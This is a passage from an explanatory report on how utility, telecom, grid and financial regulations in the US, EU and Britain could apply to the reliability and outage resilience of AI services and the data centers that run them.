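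A restoration plan has to specify the order in which services start. Replicas are useless without routing, and routing needs settings from a database. The database may need the sign-in service, which may run on machines that the control plane has to start. Engineers have to find any circular dependencies beforehand and make at least one service in each loop able to start without the others, as a black-start power station can start without power from the grid.

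Loading model weights onto a fleet of servers can work like a black start, in which each restarted power station starts the next. Suppose 10,000 servers each need a one-terabyte model over connections of 100 gigabits a second, so each copy takes 80 seconds. If central storage can supply 100 servers at a time, loading the fleet takes 100 rounds, or about 2.2 hours. If every server that has the model passes it to another, the number of loaded servers doubles each round after the first, and the whole fleet is ready after eight rounds, or about 11 minutes.

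Training teams need fewer formal drills because frequent failures already give them practice at recovery. Reflection AI's run, for example, recovered from failures 103 times in three weeks. A serving fleet may go years without restarting from a complete shutdown, so its engineers get no practice at it unless someone schedules a drill.

### Two routes for an emergency call

In June 2012 a violent storm disrupted 77 emergency call centers in six American states, with some of the worst failures in Northern Virginia. Backup generators failed at telephone exchanges, and some supposedly separate circuits shared equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then required telephone companies that carry emergency calls to certify every year that they have traced these circuits and dealt with any single point of failure. Exchanges that directly serve a call center must have 24 hours of backup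 power unless the company has taken a reasonable alternative measure.

AI customers most need the tracing of shared dependencies. A hospital with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI seems to have two independent services, but both companies buy computing from Amazon and Microsoft. Both accounts could depend on the same building, and the hospital usually can't find out whether they do. An AI company could certify to a regulator or an auditor which suppliers and regions a customer's backup shares with the main service, without publishing the data centers' addresses.

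The telephone rule also depends on a call sounding the same on either circuit. Two companies' AI models aren't interchangeable in this way, so a customer who has traced both routes still has to test both models.

### Reporting outages and bad output

American telephone companies must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the minutes lost). This rule would transfer easily because an AI provider logs every failed request. OpenAI's 57-minute incident on 19 July 2026 would have qualified if it had affected about 15,800 people. The threshold would also apply whether the company called an incident an outage or "degraded performance".

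The FCC keeps these reports confidential, partly to avoid helping attackers. Customers would learn more from a public summary, and regulators from a full account of the cause. Electricity regulators are still extending their own reporting. FERC approved a revised event-reporting standard for wind, solar and similar plants in June, according to Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas.

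Reporting wrong answers is harder than reporting missing ones, because no law limits how often a model may be wrong. The drinking-water rule that treats a failure to monitor as a violation would still work for AI, as would requiring providers to tell customers when they change the model. The EU has a partial version of such rules in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code asks for a report to the European Commission, not the public, within five days of a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights.

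### Who must serve whom?

An American electric utility usually has an exclusive right to serve an area. In exchange, state law requires it to serve anyone there who applies and pays, at approved prices, without unfair discrimination between customers. Where retailers compete, the duty to connect people falls on the company that owns the wires. Under the Communications Act of 1934, an interstate telephone company needs the FCC's permission to stop serving a community.

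AI companies have no utility-style duty to serve. They can refuse a customer, lower usage limits or withdraw a model, subject to their contracts and general laws on competition, discrimination and consumer protection. OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it gave two weeks' notice voluntarily.

A utility's duty to serve does not guarantee compensation for an outage. New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the utility Consolidated Edison was not liable to a tenant who fell on dark stairs in the 1977 blackout, because his landlord was the customer for the stair lighting. The judges feared unlimited liability if everyone hurt in a blackout could sue. Utilities mostly answer to regulators, who can fine them or change the rates they may charge.

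### What a contract promises instead

A business that buys an AI service through a cloud company is typically promised a minimum level of availability, often 99.9% a month, which allows 43 minutes of outage. If the provider misses the target, it credits part of the customer's bill, commonly 10% for a small miss and more for a large one. A hospital that pays $20,000 a month and loses the service for five hours would get $2,000 back, regardless of any harm to its patients.

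These contracts usually exclude planned maintenance, events beyond the provider's control and requests above the customer's limit. They count only errors and timeouts as failures, so a wrong answer returned on time counts as available service. Ordinary subscribers typically get the service "as is", with no availability target.

The credits a company owes for missing its target are too small to justify much redundancy. A company that needs 10,000 servers at its peak would spend about $120 million a year on a 15% reserve. If its customers paid $1.6 billion a year, all under the standard promise, and it missed the target in three months, it would owe $40 million in credits. The risk of losing customers to a rival is probably a stronger reason to buy the spare servers.

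### Who pays for idle spares?

A utility can charge all its customers for a spare transformer if regulators accept that buying it was prudent. The charge usually includes a return to shareholders on the investment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can push a company to own too much equipment. If regulators allowed a 10% return on the 1,500 spare servers in this example, which cost $600 million, the owner could earn up to $60 million in the first year from machines that mostly sit idle.

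An AI company has the opposite problem because it has to recover the cost of spare capacity in a competitive market, where a rival without spares can charge less and customers can't easily see the difference until something breaks. Some large customers already solve this by paying for reserved capacity. Others would have to pay for a reserve through higher prices, whether or not they needed it.

Regulators also have to protect other electricity customers from paying for equipment built for data centers. Texas published a draft rule in March 2026 that would require new customers of 75 MW or more to take on substantial financial obligations, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. Without them, other customers would have to pay for a power line if a developer cancelled the site after the utility had built it.

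### New American rules for data centers

The U.S. rules closest to regulating AI reliability govern how data centers affect the grid. The Federal Power Act gives FERC and NERC authority over the reliability of the high-voltage grid, but not over the reliability of AI services.

Until 2026, NERC mostly had to reach data centers through the utilities that supplied them. In May 2026 it issued an urgent alert, which it described as an interim measure while it updated its standards (NERC, 2026). The alert required action only from companies already registered with NERC, which had to report their progress by 3 August (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026).

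On 16 July, six days before the big transfer in Northern Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads (data centers and cryptocurrency mines) by 31 December. NERC already planned to file them, but according to FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the commissioners wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

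Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes the three standards as NERC drafted them in August. They cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more:

- **CLO-001** makes owners give grid planners data for their models, including how the site responds to voltage dips and what its computers are expected to do. Owners must update the data at least every 13 months.
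- **CLO-002** makes sites follow the grid operator's instructions and keep someone within reach to receive them.
- **CLO-003** requires fault recorders and a process for setting the protection equipment.

None of the drafts sets a minimum for ride-through, which NERC left for later. The standards would have given investigators better records of the July event but would not have prevented it. They passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, and they won't be binding unless FERC approves them.

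### Ride-through in Texas and in PJM's area

Texas already has a ride-through rule for large computing facilities. ERCOT, which runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's demand, began work on it in 2023, and the state's utility commission approved it on 9 July 2026. It took effect on 1 August, according to ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026).

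The voltage limits in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) almost match those PJM drafted, and the report also sets frequency limits. A site must stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for 299 seconds if the frequency falls as low as 57.5. Britain's low point in 2019, 48.8 hertz on a 50-hertz grid, corresponds to about 58.6 hertz in Texas. A Texas data center would therefore have to stay connected for nearly five minutes during such an event, unless it belonged to the load-shedding scheme.

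| | Texas | PJM | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Before FERC, with a proposed start on 16 January 2027 | Before FERC |
| Minimum ride-through | Yes | Yes | Left to a later standard |
| Sites that already exist | Mostly exempt if connected, or far enough into the process, by 14 November 2025 | One year to comply | Covered by the data and recording rules |

How reliability standards treat existing sites matters a great deal, because the buildings that disconnected from the grid in July were already running. PJM has around 10 GW of large computational load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

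A Texas site that fails to ride through has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan, and usually 180 to carry it out. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk, it can disconnect the site until the owner proves the problem is fixed. Texas operators also have emergency powers over data centers. In July the commission considered a second data center at a site with a 265.5 MW generator. The two centers together would use about 525 MW, and the developer wanted lighter obligations because that load exceeded the generator's capacity. Utility Dive reports that the commission refused, and that the second center must be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes in an emergency.

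These rules make AI less available to protect other customers' electricity supply, so an AI provider with a large Texas site has to plan for losing the site because of an official order as well as an accident.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed rapid adoption and asked for a process that would let engineers settle the details first (Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026)). Supporters of the data centers put the cost of redesigning them in the billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. Groups representing industrial electricity users and cryptocurrency companies argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose requirements on retail customers. The utility commission approved the rule anyway. ERCOT had recorded many cases since October 2022 of sites dropping off during ordinary faults. These cases are good evidence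 that the problem was real, but not that the chosen limits were the cheapest solution.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible against errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but sets no availability target or number of spares. Because a fail-safe plan is enough, a provider could comply with a system that stops whenever something goes wrong.

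The article doesn't apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The stand-alone group includes some AI used in critical infrastructure and for emergency triage, so an emergency department's triage assistant would normally have to comply from December 2027.

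Under the EU AI Act, a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares Article 15 with Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers to test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, but it doesn't require them to keep the model running.

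Two other EU laws cover outages in more detail. One is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical function to have a documented and tested plan for leaving that supplier. If the supplier provides an AI model, the plan has to include a replacement model that the firm has tested on its own work.

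DORA also lets European supervisors inspect suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, although supervisors may be able to oversee part of their services through those clouds.

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, directly covers cloud and data center companies. They need backup management and disaster recovery plans, and they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. For a cloud service, significant incidents include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, or reduced availability for over an hour that affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. An AI service sold over the internet may count as a cloud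 service, but NIS2 was not written with chatbots in mind, and each member state writes the directive into its own law.

### British equivalents

Britain has no counterpart to Article 15. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require larger cloud companies to manage risks and report serious incidents, and the government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. In November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend the regulations to data centers.

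British financial rules come closer to a utility standard. Each large bank has to identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest disruption customers or markets could bear. Since March 2025, banks have had to show they can stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank might decide that payments can stop for four hours and a chatbot for three days, and then spend its money on keeping payments running.

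The Treasury can also designate suppliers to the financial sector as critical third parties, which places them under the regulators' direct oversight. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any, and urged it to name the critical AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

### Should AI count as essential infrastructure?

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law of networks and utilities suits an industry with so few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. Among other measures, they favor a public alternative to the private companies and rules that make powerful suppliers treat customers equally. Their main concern is market power. Reliability is another reason to apply utility law, because one outage can stop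 work at thousands of organizations, none of which can inspect the provider's backups or persuade it to buy more. Utilities are also coming to depend on cloud services, and NERC has a project on the risks of using third-party providers, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*.

Opponents worry that utility rules protect the companies that already dominate. Adam Thierer made this argument about social media in *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* (2012), citing AT&T's long telephone monopoly. Redundancy rules would support part of this argument, because companies with fewer sites need proportionally more spare capacity. If every provider had to survive the loss of a region, a company with six equal regions would need 20% more capacity than its peak demand, while a start-up with 100 servers at one site would need another 100 elsewhere. Regulators could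 exempt small providers, as NERC does with its 50 MW threshold, but a company near the threshold would then have a reason not to grow.

Others object to the dependence itself. If the law guaranteed that a triage assistant would always be available, hospitals would have less reason to keep the extra nurses who make it safe to switch the assistant off. A strict duty to serve could also punish a provider for withdrawing a faulty model. Water law avoids this problem because a utility can keep pumping while it tells people to boil the water. An AI law would need a similar exception for safety stops.

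Electricity customers need utilities to have a duty to serve mainly because few places have two sets of wires. An AI customer can usually buy from several companies, though those companies may share suppliers and their models may make the same mistakes. That favors DORA's approach of putting the first duty on banks, as the customers, because they know which of their services people can't do without. Hospitals and emergency services outside DORA's scope could follow the same approach if AI companies told them enough about their suppliers to choose a backup that doesn't depend on the same ones.
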